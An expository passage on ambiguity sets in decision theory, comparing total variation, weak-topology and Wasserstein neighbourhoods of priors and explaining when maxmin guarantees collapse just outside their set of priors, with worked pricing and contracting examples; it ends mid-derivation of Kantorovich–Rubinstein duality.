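# Wasserstein distance and other weak, convex metrics as neighbourhoods of priors

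## What is a neighbourhood of a prior?

A neighbourhood of a prior is the set of all probability distributions within a chosen distance of that prior. Economists, statisticians and operations researchers use neighbourhoods to plan for the possibility that their prior is slightly wrong. There are many ways to measure the distance between two distributions, and the choice affects which distributions count as close to the prior. A leading measure is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

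### Priors, sets of priors and the maxmin rule

In decision theory, a state describes everything relevant that the decision-maker does not know, such as how much a buyer is willing to pay. A prior is a probability distribution over states, held before evidence arrives. A decision's expected payoff under a prior is the average of its payoffs across the states, weighted by each state's probability. In the classical theory, the decision-maker settles on one prior and picks the decision with the highest expected payoff.

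A thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 casts doubt on the assumption of a single prior. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B holds 100 balls, also black or red, but in an unknown proportion. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn pays $100. Many people do not mind which colour they bet on, but would rather bet on urn A than on urn B. No single prior fits these choices. Preferring to bet on black from A rather than black from B implies that black has a probability below one half in B. The same is true of red, so the two probabilities would add up to less than one.

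Gilboa and Schmeidler suggested in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (a 1986 working paper, published in a journal in 1989) that a person facing urn B has too little information to form one prior and so considers a set of them. Being averse to uncertainty, the person values each bet at its lowest expected payoff over the set. Suppose the set contains every share of black balls between 30% and 70%. Then a bet on either black or red from urn B is worth $30, while either bet on urn A is worth $50.

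Such a set of priors is an ambiguity set. The payoff guarantee of a decision is its lowest expected payoff over all priors in the ambiguity set, and the maxmin rule picks the decision with the highest payoff guarantee. In symbols, if Π is the ambiguity set and u(x, θ) is the payoff of decision x in state θ, the rule is to

maximise over x: inf { E_μ[u(x, θ)] : μ in Π },

where E_μ is the average under the prior μ, and the infimum ("inf") stands in for the minimum because a lowest value need not exist.

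Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this rule from conditions on preferences. The two main conditions are certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion. Certainty-independence requires that mixing two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, does not change the person's preference between them. Uncertainty aversion requires that a person who is indifferent between two options like a mixture of them at least as much as either. Urn B shows why the second condition is plausible. Someone who tosses a fair coin to decide between black and red wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so the mixture hedges against the unknown composition. Together with some standard conditions, these two hold exactly when the person behaves as if applying the maxmin rule to some closed, convex set of priors. This set is unique unless the person is indifferent between all options.

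Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, describe the rule as a game against a malignant Nature, which moves after the decision-maker and picks whatever hurts them most. They also point out that the size of the set reflects both how little the decision-maker knows and how cautious they are. An outsider who sees only a large set cannot tell which of the two made it large.

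The theorem doesn't specify which priors belong in the set. It also doesn't define closeness between states, so there is no obvious sense in which a prior could lie just outside the set.

### A seller who believes the valuation is 10

In a simple pricing example, a seller posts a price p for one item. The buyer buys it if their valuation, the most they would pay, is at least p. The state is the valuation, and the seller's expected revenue is p times the probability that the valuation is at least p.

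Suppose the seller believes that the valuation is 10 dollars. The seller's prior is the point mass at 10, the distribution that puts all probability on that one state. The best price is 10 dollars, which brings in 10 dollars.

The seller is unlikely to be quite so sure. Asked to elaborate, he or she might say that the valuation is "almost certainly 10", or "10, give or take". These are different statements, and they correspond to different changes in the prior:

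- In the one-cent shift, all the probability moves from 10 to 9.99. The seller was certain, and wrong by a cent.
- In the one-in-ten zero, nine tenths of the probability stays at 10 and one tenth moves to 0. The seller was exactly right about most buyers, but one in ten does not want the item at all.

Statisticians have long known both kinds of error. In *Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1973) listed among the reasons why statistical models are never exactly true "local inaccuracies", such as rounding, and "gross errors", such as a misplaced decimal point or a measurement from the wrong population. Hampel thought local inaccuracies were usually less harmful. From the figures then available, for engineering, industrial and medical data among others, Hampel concluded that 5–10% of the values in a data set are usually gross errors. A tenth of the probability could therefore plausibly be in the wrong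 place.

One of the most widely used distances between distributions puts the one-cent shift farther from the point mass at 10 than the other altered prior, though most people would probably say the shift is closer.

### Total variation distance

The total variation distance between two priors μ and ν is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

TV(μ, ν) = sup { |μ(A) − ν(A)| : A an event }.

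This distance runs from 0, for identical priors, to 1. In the one-cent shift, the event that the valuation is exactly 10 has probability 1 under the original prior and 0 under the altered prior, so the distance is 1, the maximum. In the one-in-ten zero, the same event has probabilities 1 and 0.9. No other event has a larger difference in probability, so the distance is 0.1.

Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, a survey of ten such measures, give two equivalent descriptions. When there are countably many states, total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of the individual states, which for the one-in-ten zero is half of 0.1 + 0.1. It is also the smallest probability with which two random quantities can differ, if one follows μ and the other follows ν. (Some authors leave out the half and report values twice as large.)

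Total variation distance is useful because it limits how much any decision's expected payoff can differ between two priors. If the payoffs lie between 0 and M, the difference is at most M times the distance. At a price of 10, the seller's revenue is either 0 or 10, so a change of size 0.1 in the prior can lower expected revenue by at most 1 dollar. Giving the buyer a value of 0 with probability 0.1 lowers it by exactly that much, from 10 to 9.

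Total variation also measures how well a single draw can distinguish two priors. Suppose someone picks one of the priors by a fair coin toss, draws a state from it and asks an observer which prior it came from. The observer's best guess is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. This probability is 1 for the one-cent shift, because an observer who sees the valuation to the cent can always tell 10 from 9.99. It is 0.55 for the one-in-ten zero.

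But this reading also shows why the measure suits the seller badly. It depends on being able to tell the two valuations apart, which the seller cannot do. The definition does not take into account how far apart two states are, so moving all the probability from 10 to 9.99 gives a distance of 1, the same as moving it from 10 to 5,000.

### The weak topology

The weak topology, another standard notion of closeness in probability theory, takes account of how near the states are to one another. Under it, a sequence of priors μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, … converges to μ when, for every bounded continuous function h of the state, the average of h under μₙ tends to the average of h under μ.

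The average of h under a point mass is the value of h at that point. For the point masses at 9.9, 9.99, 9.999 and so on, the averages are therefore h(9.9), h(9.99), h(9.999), …, which tend to h(10) because h is continuous. So these point masses converge to the point mass at 10, although each of them is at distance 1 from it in total variation.

The other kind of error can also vanish in the weak topology. If successive priors put probability 0.1, then 0.01, then 0.001 and so on, on a valuation of 0 and the rest on 10, the average of h starts at 0.9 h(10) + 0.1 h(0), and the weight on h(0) shrinks to zero. This sequence also converges in total variation. Every sequence that converges in total variation converges in the weak topology, but not the other way round, so more priors count as near neighbours in the weak topology.

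Because h must be bounded, a valuation that is 10 + n with probability 1/n and 10 otherwise converges to the point mass at 10 as n grows, even though its mean is always 11. The definition also does not guarantee that expectations converge for functions that jump, since h must be continuous. The seller's revenue at a price of 10 jumps from 0 to 10 as the valuation reaches 10, so a worst-case guarantee can collapse at priors very close to the ones it covers.

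The weak topology depends on a judgement about which states are close together, because continuity can't be defined without one. In *Robust Robustness*, a paper on how well maxmin guarantees hold up, Ball and Kattwinkel (2024) interpret close states as those the decision-maker finds hard to tell apart when forming beliefs. Their example is a seller who cannot confidently choose between two priors that differ only in whether some of the probability is on a valuation of $10.23 or $10.24.

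This judgement is easy to make by accident. Suppose the seller models the buyer as having one of two valuations, 0 or 10, and treats them as unrelated. The model then allows only for errors in the two probabilities, and a sequence of priors converges in the weak topology exactly when it converges in total variation. If the seller instead treats 0 and 10 as points on a line of possible valuations, the same prior also has neighbours in which the valuations differ slightly from 0 and 10. Ball and Kattwinkel recommend the second view for many models with finitely many states.

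The weak topology determines which sequences of priors converge, but not whether the one-cent shift is a larger or smaller change than the one-in-ten zero. Comparing their sizes requires a metric, which assigns a distance to every pair of priors. Many metrics give the same convergence as the weak topology but assign different distances.

### The definition, for any metric

Let D be a metric on priors, C a set of priors and r a positive number. Ball and Kattwinkel define the neighbourhood of C with radius r as

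N_D(C, r) = { μ : inf { D(μ, ν) : ν in C } ≤ r },

that is, all priors within distance r of the set. When C contains a single reference prior, the neighbourhood is a ball around it.

With total variation and a radius of 0.1, the neighbourhood of the point mass at 10 consists of the priors that put probability at least 0.9 on a valuation of exactly 10. The prior with a one-in-ten chance of a zero valuation is just inside this set, but the prior that shifts the valuation by one cent is outside it. For any price p up to 10, the worst prior in the set puts probability 0.1 on 0, so the seller's guaranteed expected revenue is 0.9p. The maxmin price is therefore still 10, with a guarantee of 9. Although the seller has allowed for a good deal of error, this price earns nothing if the buyer's valuation is 9.99.

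If D is the Wasserstein distance, the membership is reversed. At the same radius, the neighbourhood contains the one-cent shift, which is at distance 0.01, but not the one-in-ten chance of a zero valuation, which is at distance 1. Under any metric that induces the weak topology, every neighbourhood of the point mass at 10 contains the point masses at all valuations close enough to 10, whereas a total variation neighbourhood with a radius below 1 contains no point mass except the one at 10.

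The definition also covers a seller who starts from a set of priors. Let C be the set of all priors that put the valuation between 9 and 11. Its total variation neighbourhood of radius 0.1 contains every prior that gives this range a probability of at least 0.9.

### Why not one prior, or all of them?

If a decision-maker ignores doubts about a prior and optimises anyway, the optimisation tends to exploit the prior's errors. A decision that looks best under the prior may look best partly because those errors favour it. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the operations research literature, note that several fields have discovered this effect separately and given it different names, including "overfitting" and the "optimizer's curse".

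The opposite course is to admit every prior. The set then includes the point mass on whichever state is worst for the decision, so this amounts to ignoring probabilities. The seller would have to allow for a buyer who values the item at 0, so every price would have a guarantee of 0 and the maxmin rule would rank all prices equally. In less extreme problems, where the decision-maker can rule out some states, planning for the worst remaining state yields advice, but Kuhn and colleagues consider it often too conservative for practical use.

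Ambiguity sets lie between these extremes, and neighbourhoods are one kind. In 1958 Herbert Scarf studied how much stock to order when one knows only the mean and variance of demand, and much of the early work also fixed a few averages. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the drawback is that very different distributions can share the same averages, so such a set always includes some that ample data would rule out. A neighbourhood has an adjustable radius, which a decision-maker can reduce after gathering more data. As the radius approaches zero, the set shrinks to the reference prior.

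In pricing theory, Bergemann and Schlag's *Robust monopoly pricing* (2011) studies a seller who knows only that the true distribution of valuations lies near a given model. The maxmin price is lower than the price the seller would charge if sure of the model. The neighbourhoods are defined by the Prokhorov metric, which induces the weak topology. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026) treats the same kind of problem with a Wasserstein ball around a reference distribution, and recovers ordinary posted pricing when the ball shrinks to a point.

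The choice of metric matters in practice even when the radius stays the same. *Safety-Performance Frontiers in Data-Driven Monopoly Pricing* (2026) compares Wasserstein and Kolmogorov neighbourhoods, using regret, the revenue a seller forgoes, as the measure of performance. The Kolmogorov distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions. Like total variation, it is 1 for the one-cent shift and 0.1 for the one-in-ten zero. For some classes of distributions, a seller who keeps worst-case regret within a tight limit under the Kolmogorov distance cannot also minimise worst-case regret under the Wasserstein distance.

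A decision based on a neighbourhood still depends partly on a doubtful judgement. Under the maxmin rule, a prior at the edge of the set counts as much as the reference prior at its centre, while a prior just beyond the edge doesn't count at all. Ball and Kattwinkel observe that a decision-maker who finds it hard to name an exact prior may find it just as hard to name an exact ambiguity set, and that some priors will always lie just outside the set unless it contains every prior.

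## Why can a worst-case guarantee collapse just outside its set of priors?

A payoff guarantee holds only for the priors in the ambiguity set. A decision-maker who is unsure where the set should end also needs to know how the decision performs just outside it. Ball and Kattwinkel devised a test for this and applied it to well-known maxmin solutions in economics. Several failed because their expected payoff drops by a fixed amount, in some cases to the lowest possible value, at priors arbitrarily close to the set.

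### The definition of a robust guarantee

Let Π be the ambiguity set and x a decision. The payoff guarantee of x over Π is robust if, for every sequence of priors μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, … that converges in the weak topology to a prior in Π or on its boundary,

lim inf E_μₙ[u(x, θ)] ≥ inf { E_μ[u(x, θ)] : μ in Π }.

The left side is the lowest level that the expected payoffs keep approaching, no matter how far along the sequence we go. A robust guarantee may therefore fail outside the set, but only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the priors approach the set. If a guarantee is not robust, the expected payoff can fall short of it by some fixed amount, such as one dollar, at priors arbitrarily close to the set.

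If the ambiguity set is compact, the guarantee is robust exactly when a slight change to the set cannot make the guarantee drop suddenly.

A guarantee can fail this test only because the test uses the weak topology. In total variation, every guarantee would pass, because priors close to the set give nearly the same expected payoff as priors inside it. Every guarantee over the set of all priors also passes, since no prior lies outside that set.

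The seller who is certain that the valuation is 10 fails the test because of the one-cent shift. The seller who allows for errors in total variation also fails, because the same shift destroys the guarantee of 9 dollars.

### A seller who knows only the median

Suppose the seller knows only that the median valuation is m. This means the valuation is at least m with probability at least one half, and at most m with probability at least one half. The ambiguity set contains every prior with median m.

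A price of m sells with probability at least one half under all of these priors, so it guarantees m/2. No other price guarantees as much, because under the prior that puts half the probability on 0 and half on m, a price p below m earns p/2 and a price above m earns nothing. Ball and Kattwinkel report that posting m is the only selling mechanism of any kind, including random prices, that guarantees m/2.

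If m is 10, the guarantee is 5 dollars. If the upper half of the probability moves from 10 to 9.99, the buyer never pays 10 and revenue is 0. A point mass at 10 also has a median of 10, and moving it down by one cent also reduces revenue to 0.

In this example, the seller can avoid the problem at little cost by charging 9.90 dollars. This price guarantees 4.95 dollars, and the guarantee is robust because a buyer who values the item at 10 still buys after a small fall in valuation. But robustness is a property of the limit as errors shrink to zero, so it doesn't determine how large an error the guarantee can withstand. If the valuation falls to 9.89, the price of 9.90 also earns nothing.

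There is also no best price among those with robust guarantees. A price of 9.95 has a higher guarantee than 9.90, and 9.99 has a higher one still, but the guarantee at 10 is not robust. Ball and Kattwinkel advise against restricting the choice to decisions with robust guarantees, because there may be no such decisions, or the best of them may be dominated by a decision whose guarantee is not robust. They prefer to enlarge the ambiguity set.

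### Saddle points

Economists usually find a maxmin decision by solving the game against Nature as a zero-sum game in which both sides move at once and Nature's move is a prior from the ambiguity set. A saddle point is a decision x* and a prior μ* that are best replies to each other:

E_μ*[u(x, θ)] ≤ E_μ*[u(x*, θ)] ≤ E_μ[u(x*, θ)] for every available decision x and every prior μ in Π.

The second inequality implies that μ* is the worst prior in the set for x*, so the guarantee of x* is its expected payoff under μ*. The first implies that no other decision has a higher expected payoff under μ*, so none can have a higher guarantee. Finding a saddle point therefore solves the maxmin problem.

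In the median example, the saddle point consists of the price m and the prior that puts half its probability on 0 and half on m. The price is ideal for selling to a buyer who values the item at exactly m, but it earns nothing from a buyer who values the item at slightly less. Nature's prior puts no probability on such buyers, so it gives the seller no reason to account for them.

The saddle point also shows how much a maxmin solution depends on the choice of ambiguity set. Ball and Kattwinkel show that any prior and a decision optimal under it form a saddle point for every ambiguity set that contains this prior and no prior under which the decision does worse. For example, a price of 10 is optimal under the prior that puts probability one half on 0 and one half on 10. The largest suitable ambiguity set contains all priors under which the valuation is at least 10 with probability at least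 one half, and the smallest contains only the original prior. The price of 10 is a maxmin price for both of these sets and for every set between them.

So it is not very hard for a mechanism to qualify as "maxmin optimal" when the analyst is free to choose the set of priors. Ball and Kattwinkel use this to question the common view in the field that mechanisms designed for the worst case tend to be simple. A posted price is simple, but it would also be optimal for an ordinary seller who believed that only two valuations were possible.

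### Worst-case priors with finitely many states

The collapse in the median example follows from a general theorem about adverse selection problems with transfers, in which one party has private information and money can change hands. A seller offers a menu of deals to a buyer whose type θ only the buyer knows. Each deal combines an allocation q, such as an item or a quantity, with a payment t. The buyer gains v(q, θ) − t, and the seller gains t minus a nonnegative cost. The buyer picks the deal they like best, or walks away with nothing.

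One type is weaker than another if it never values an allocation more than the other does, and values it strictly less whenever the other type's value is positive. The theorem assumes that every type has weaker types arbitrarily close to it. Valuations on a line meet this condition, since a valuation of 9.99 is weaker than one of 10.

Ball and Kattwinkel prove that the seller's guarantee is not robust if a saddle point gives the seller a positive expected payoff and its prior has finite support, meaning that all the probability is on finitely many types.

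The proof is easiest to follow when the seller's cost depends only on the allocation. A type is profitable if it has positive probability under Nature's prior and the seller gains from that type's deal. At least one type is profitable, because the seller's expected payoff is positive. The first step is to show that some profitable type gains nothing from its own deal, so its participation constraint binds.

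Suppose instead that every profitable type gained something. There are finitely many such types, so their smallest gain, ε, is positive. The seller could raise the payment in each profitable type's deal by ε and withdraw all other deals. The profitable types would still accept, and since their payments all rise equally, none would want to switch to another's deal. Any other type would either take one of these deals, which earns the seller a profit, or walk away, which costs the seller nothing. The seller's expected payoff would therefore rise by at least ε times the probability of a profitable type. But at a saddle point the seller's menu is already optimal under Nature's prior, so at least one profitable type must gain nothing.

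Now take a profitable type θ₀ that gains nothing from its deal (q₀, t₀), and let θ′ be a nearby weaker type that chooses the deal (q′, t′). Then

0 = v(q₀, θ₀) − t₀ ≥ v(q′, θ₀) − t′ ≥ v(q′, θ′) − t′ ≥ 0.

The first inequality holds because θ₀ could have chosen the other deal, the second because θ′ is the weaker type, and the third because θ′ could have refused to buy. The chain starts and ends at zero, so all its terms are equal, and both types value q′ at exactly t′. But if that value were positive, θ′ would value q′ strictly less than θ₀ does. So t′ is at most zero, and the seller earns nothing from θ′.

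The last step is to move the probability of θ₀ to θ′. This lowers the seller's expected payoff by at least that probability times the profit from θ₀, however close θ′ is to θ₀. In the median example, θ₀ is a valuation of 10, which has probability one half and yields a profit of 10 dollars, so the seller loses 5 dollars, the whole guarantee.

The theorem doesn't cover saddle points in which Nature spreads probability over a continuum of types, or problems in which the parties cannot exchange money. In those cases, one has to examine the payoff itself.

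### Jumps in the payoff

For a fixed decision, the payoff is a function of the state. This function is lower semicontinuous at a state if it cannot suddenly drop when the state changes slightly, though it may jump up. Revenue from a price of 10 is lower semicontinuous everywhere except at a valuation of 10.

Ball and Kattwinkel relate robustness to these jumps as follows, for bounded payoffs:

- The guarantee is robust over every ambiguity set exactly when the payoff is continuous.
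- It is robust over every closed ambiguity set exactly when the payoff is lower semicontinuous. A closed set contains the limits of all its convergent sequences.
- When the set contains a single prior, the guarantee is robust exactly when that prior gives probability zero to the states where lower semicontinuity fails.
- Over a given closed set, it is enough that every prior in the set gives those states probability zero.

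If a seller is certain of one prior, the guarantee of a posted price is thus robust unless the prior puts positive probability on a valuation exactly equal to that price. For example, if the prior is a smooth bell-shaped curve around 10, a price of 9 has a robust guarantee. More generally, if an ambiguity set is closed and every prior in it has a density, all guarantees in the monopoly pricing problem are robust. The density condition rules out the point masses that made the median example fail.

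The collapse also depends on a convention about ties. In the median example, a buyer who values the item at exactly 10 is indifferent to buying at 10, and the model assumes that this buyer buys. If this buyer left instead, revenue would be lower semicontinuous and the guarantee would be robust. But the guarantee would be 0, because Nature could still put half the probability on 0 and half on 10.

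*Robust Tournaments* (2025), a paper on prize schedules for contests, applies the continuity condition to its own solution. The unknown state describes the noise in the contest, and the payoff is contestants' equilibrium effort. Effort is bounded and varies continuously with the state, so the guarantee is robust for every fixed prize schedule.

The fourth condition is sufficient but not necessary. Some ambiguity sets have a property called richness, which makes the guarantee of every decision with bounded payoffs robust, even if the payoffs have jumps.

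### Guarantees that fail the test

In 2008 Bergemann and Schlag studied a seller who knows only the lowest and highest possible valuations and wants to limit regret, which is the buyer's valuation minus the seller's revenue. Ball and Kattwinkel recount that the best policy is a random price, and that its form depends on whether the lowest valuation is more than 1/e (about 37%) of the highest.

Suppose valuations lie between 5 and 10 dollars, which puts the seller above the threshold. The optimal policy charges exactly 5 with probability 1 − ln 2, about 0.31, and otherwise draws a price between 5 and 10 with density 1/p. A buyer with valuation v then pays 1.53 + (v − 5) dollars on average, so regret is about 3.47 dollars for every valuation in this range. But a buyer who values the item at 4.99 dollars never buys, and regret jumps to 4.99 dollars. Ball and Kattwinkel's repaired policy spreads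 the probability at 5 over lower prices.

When the highest valuation is 10 dollars, the threshold is 3.68 dollars. If the lowest valuation is below that threshold, the seller draws the price from the density 1/p between 3.68 and 10. No single price has positive probability, so regret varies continuously with the valuation, and the guarantee is robust.

A guarantee can also collapse because someone's behaviour jumps, even when no payments are involved. In Hu and Weng's 2021 model of persuasion, a sender wants a receiver to act, and the receiver acts only when they think a claim is at least 50% likely to be true. The sender designs a test of the claim knowing only the average of the receiver's belief before the test and the range in which that belief lies.

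Suppose the lowest possible belief is 20%. When the average is close enough to this minimum, the optimal test is always positive if the claim is true and positive a quarter of the time if it is false. A receiver who starts at 20% sees a positive result with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, which raises the belief to 0.2/0.4, or exactly 50%, just enough to act. A receiver who starts at 19% reaches only about 48% and never acts. If Nature's prior puts probability p on the lowest belief, an arbitrarily small downward shift of that belief therefore lowers the probability of action by 0.4p, which is 0.36 when p is 0.9.

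*Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (Guo and Shmaya, working paper 2022, journal version 2023) studies a principal, such as a university administration, who must approve or reject a project an agent proposes. Only the agent knows which projects are available, and the agent may hide those the principal would prefer. The principal wants to limit regret, defined as the value to the principal of the best available project minus what the principal gets. In the simplest version, the agent proposes one project. Let each project be worth between 0 and 1 to the principal and between 1/2 and 1 to the agent.

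No rule can keep regret below 1/3. Consider a project worth 1 to the agent and 2/3 to the principal. If the principal approves it with probability above 1/2, the agent will propose it even when there is another project worth 1/2 to the agent and 1 to the principal. The principal then loses at least 1/3. If the principal approves it with probability 1/2 or less, and it is the only project, the principal loses at least half of 2/3, which is also 1/3.

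The optimal rule achieves this bound. The principal always approves projects worth at least 2/3 to the principal, and approves any other project with probability equal to 1/2 divided by its value to the agent. The agent's expected payoff from proposing one of these other projects is therefore 1/2.

Ball and Kattwinkel examine the rule when two projects are available. The first is worth 1/2 to the agent and 1 to the principal, and the second is worth 1 to the agent and 0 to the principal. The agent expects 1/2 from proposing either, and the model breaks the tie in the principal's favour, so the principal gets 1 and has no regret. If the first project is worth 0.499 to the agent, the agent proposes the second. The principal then gets 0 whether or not the principal approves it, and regret is 1, three times the supposed maximum.

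*Robust Contracting for Sequential Search* (Durandard, Vaidya and Xu, 2025) studies an agent who searches for a good project on a principal's behalf. The agent can pay to investigate projects one after another and then submits one of the results. The principal knows of only one available project. Every optimal contract resembles debt because the agent receives nothing unless the result exceeds a threshold. Without the threshold, the agent might stop searching too early.

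According to Ball and Kattwinkel, such a contract guarantees the principal the entire expected surplus from the known project. If that project yields 10 on average and costs 4 to investigate, the principal is sure of 6. But if it is the only project and costs 4.01, the agent is better off not investigating it, and the principal gets 0. The contract achieves the highest possible guarantee by leaving the agent no margin, so underestimating the cost even slightly eliminates the guarantee.

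### Guarantees that pass

In 2018, Carrasco and several co-authors returned to the seller who wants a revenue guarantee, but assumed that the seller knows the buyer's mean valuation and an upper limit on the mean of its square. If the seller knew only the mean, no policy could guarantee any revenue. The optimal policy draws the price from a continuous density over an interval, so expected revenue varies continuously with the valuation. Ball and Kattwinkel conclude from this continuity that the guarantee is robust. In one case that they plot, Nature's prior has a point mass at the top of the interval. A point mass does no harm if the payoff has no jump there, and here it has none because the seller charges exactly that price with probability zero.

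In Carroll's 2017 model, a seller of several goods knows the distribution of valuations for each good but not how the valuations are related. The maxmin policy sells each good separately, at the price that would be best if it were the only one. This guarantee is robust provided that, for each good, the valuation equals the posted price with probability zero. Total revenue from separate prices depends only on the separate distributions, so it is the same under every prior in the set. If a valuation had positive probability of equalling its price, shifting that probability to a slightly lower valuation would lose those sales under any of these priors.

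Carroll's linear contracts, from a 2015 paper, show that a guarantee can be robust even when the payoff jumps. An employer pays a worker a fixed share of output. The employer knows some of the worker's possible actions, each with a cost and a distribution of output, but there may be others. Suppose the share is one half and a known action yields 10 on average at a cost of 1 to the worker. That action gives the worker 5 − 1 = 4 on average, so the worker will choose another only if it gives at least 4. Since costs are not negative, the worker's half of expected output must be at least 4 whichever action the worker chooses. The employer keeps the other half, so the employer is also guaranteed at least 4 on average.

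The employer's profit can still jump when the worker switches actions, so the continuity conditions do not show whether the guarantee collapses. Ball and Kattwinkel instead directly bound how far profit can fall below the guarantee. They measure the distance between the worker's actual options and those the employer allowed for, counting changes in both cost and output. If the worker's share is one half, profit can fall below the guarantee by at most twice this distance. If the known action costs 1.01 instead of 1, the worker can still secure 3.99, and the employer's guarantee falls by only 0.01. A smaller share for the worker weakens the bound. At one tenth, the shortfall can be up to 18 times the distance.

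The exception is a contract that pays nothing. It can guarantee the employer a positive profit if the worker has a productive action that costs nothing, because the model assumes that an indifferent worker does what the employer prefers. If that action has even a small cost, an unpaid worker who can be idle at no cost will be idle, and the employer's profit is 0.

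## How is the Wasserstein distance built from distances between states?

The Wasserstein distance measures how close two priors are with a number, which the weak topology does not provide. It is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one prior into the other. It starts from a ground metric d, which gives the distance d(x, y) between any two states x and y. For valuations, an obvious choice is the difference in dollars, |x − y|, so 10 and 9.99 are 0.01 apart.

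### Couplings

A plan for moving probability specifies how much goes from each state to each other state. Mathematically, it is a coupling of the priors μ and ν, which is a joint distribution of two states x and y whose marginals (the distributions of x alone and y alone) are μ and ν respectively. The probability of the pair (x, y) is the amount that moves from x to y, or the amount that stays in place if x = y.

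For example, let μ put half its probability on a valuation of 0 and half on 10, like Nature's prior in the median example. Let ν put a quarter on 0 and three quarters on 8. Write a for the probability that stays at 0. It lies between 0 and 1/4, and it determines the rest of the coupling:

| | to 0 | to 8 | total under μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 0 | a | 1/2 − a | 1/2 |
| from 10 | 1/4 − a | 1/4 + a | 1/2 |
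| total under ν | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 |

The average distance moved is

8(1/2 − a) + 10(1/4 − a) + 2(1/4 + a) = 7 − 16a.

At least one coupling always exists, because x and y can be independent. Here independence gives a = 1/8 and an average distance of 5. This distance is larger than necessary because some probability moves from 10 to 0 and some from 0 to 8. Sending the probability at 10 to 8 instead, and leaving the probability at 0 in place, replaces moves of 10 and 8 with moves of 2 and 0. This reduces the average distance by 16 per unit of probability swapped, which explains the 16 in the formula.

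The best plan makes a as large as possible, which is 1/4. A quarter of the probability then stays at 0, another quarter moves from 0 to 8, and half moves from 10 to 8. The average distance is 8/4 + 2/2 = 3.

### The definition

The Wasserstein distance of order 1 is

W(μ, ν) = inf { E_γ[d(x, y)] : γ a coupling of μ and ν }.

In the example, the Wasserstein distance is 3. For priors on the real line, and in much more general spaces, some coupling attains the infimum. The distance can be infinite if a prior puts too much probability on very remote states, so the usual definition includes only priors whose average distance from some fixed state is finite.

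When one of the priors is a point mass, there is only one coupling, because all the probability starts from the same state. The distance from the point mass at 10 to a prior ν is therefore the average of |v − 10| when the valuation v follows ν. This gives the earlier figures of 0.01 for the one-cent shift and 1 for the one-in-ten chance of a zero valuation. The distance between two point masses is the ground distance between their states.

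The Wasserstein distance induces the weak topology only under conditions such as a bounded ground metric. For example, if a valuation is 10 + n with probability 1/n and 10 otherwise, its distribution converges weakly to the point mass at 10 as n grows, but its Wasserstein distance from that point mass stays at 1.

### The area between two distribution functions

For valuations on a line, there is a formula that does not require a search over couplings. Let F(t) and G(t) be the probabilities that μ and ν give to valuations of at most t. Then

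W(μ, ν) = ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| dt,

the area between the two cumulative distribution functions.

The reason is that, at any point t on the line, the probability at or below t has to change from F(t) to G(t), so every plan must carry at least |F(t) − G(t)| across t. A move from x to y crosses each point between them once, and its length is the length of that interval. The average distance moved is therefore the probability that crosses t, integrated over all t, so it can't be less than the area between F and G.

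A plan that preserves order reaches this bound. It sends the lowest 1% of μ to the lowest 1% of ν, the next 1% to the next, and so on. Under this plan, all movement across t is in one direction, because probability crossing t in opposite directions would reverse its order.

In the example, F is 1/2 between 0 and 10, while G is 1/4 between 0 and 8 and 1 from 8 on. The gap between F and G is 1/4 between 0 and 8, which contributes an area of 2, and 1/2 between 8 and 10, which contributes 1, so the total is again 3.

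The formula relies on the ordering of points on a line. Vershik (2005) remarks in *Kantorovich Metric* that there are apparently no explicit formulas in two or more dimensions. If a state consists of a buyer's valuations for two goods, for example, one generally has to solve for the best coupling.

### Why it is a metric

A metric must be symmetric, be zero only between identical priors, and satisfy the triangle inequality. The Wasserstein distance is symmetric because reversing every move in a plan from μ to ν gives a plan from ν to μ that moves the same probability over the same distances. If the distance is zero, an optimal coupling puts all its probability on pairs with x = y, so its marginals μ and ν are equal.

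The triangle inequality requires that W(μ, ρ) be at most W(μ, ν) + W(ν, ρ) for any third prior ρ. The natural idea is to carry out the best plan from μ to ν and then the best plan from ν to ρ. But neither plan specifies which part of the probability arriving at a state of ν should leave for which state of ρ. The standard remedy is to glue the two couplings together along ν. Draw the middle state y from ν. Given y, draw x as the first coupling prescribes and, independently, draw z as the second prescribes. With finitely many states, the probability of the triple is

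γ(x, y) γ′(y, z) / ν(y),

where γ and γ′ are the two couplings and the formula covers states y with positive probability.

In this joint distribution x follows μ and z follows ρ, so the pair (x, z) is a coupling of μ and ρ. Since d(x, z) is at most d(x, y) + d(y, z), the average of d(x, z) is at most W(μ, ν) + W(ν, ρ). W(μ, ρ) is the smallest average distance over all couplings of μ and ρ, so it is also at most this sum.

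Suppose ρ puts half its probability on 0 and half on 8. The best plan from ν to ρ moves a quarter of the probability from 8 to 0, so the average distance moved is 2. Gluing sends a third of whatever arrives at 8 to 0, regardless of where it came from. The average distance through ν is 3 + 2 = 5. Going straight from each x to its final z reduces this to about 3.67, since some probability went from 0 to 8 and back. The best direct plan moves the upper half from 10 to 8, for an average distance of 1.

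### Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality

Couplings give upper bounds on the distance: any plan shows that the distance is no larger than the plan's cost. A second description gives lower bounds. It uses functions f of the state with Lipschitz constant 1, meaning that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for all states x and y. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem equates the distance with the largest difference in averages over such functions:

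W(μ, ν) = sup { E_ν[f] − E_μ[f] : f has Lipschitz constant 1 }.

With finitely many states, the theorem follows from linear programming. Write γ(x, y) for the probability that moves from x to y. Finding the best coupling means choosing nonnegative numbers γ(x, y) to

minimise Σ d(x, y) γ(x, y), subject to Σ_y γ(x, y) = μ(x) for every x and Σ_x γ(x, y) = ν(y) for every y.

Every linear program has a dual program with one variable for each constraint. Here there is a variable a(x) for each origin and a variable b(y) for each destination, and the dual is to

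maximise Σ b(y) ν(y) − Σ a(x) μ(x), subject to b(y) − a(x) ≤ d(x, y) for all x and y.

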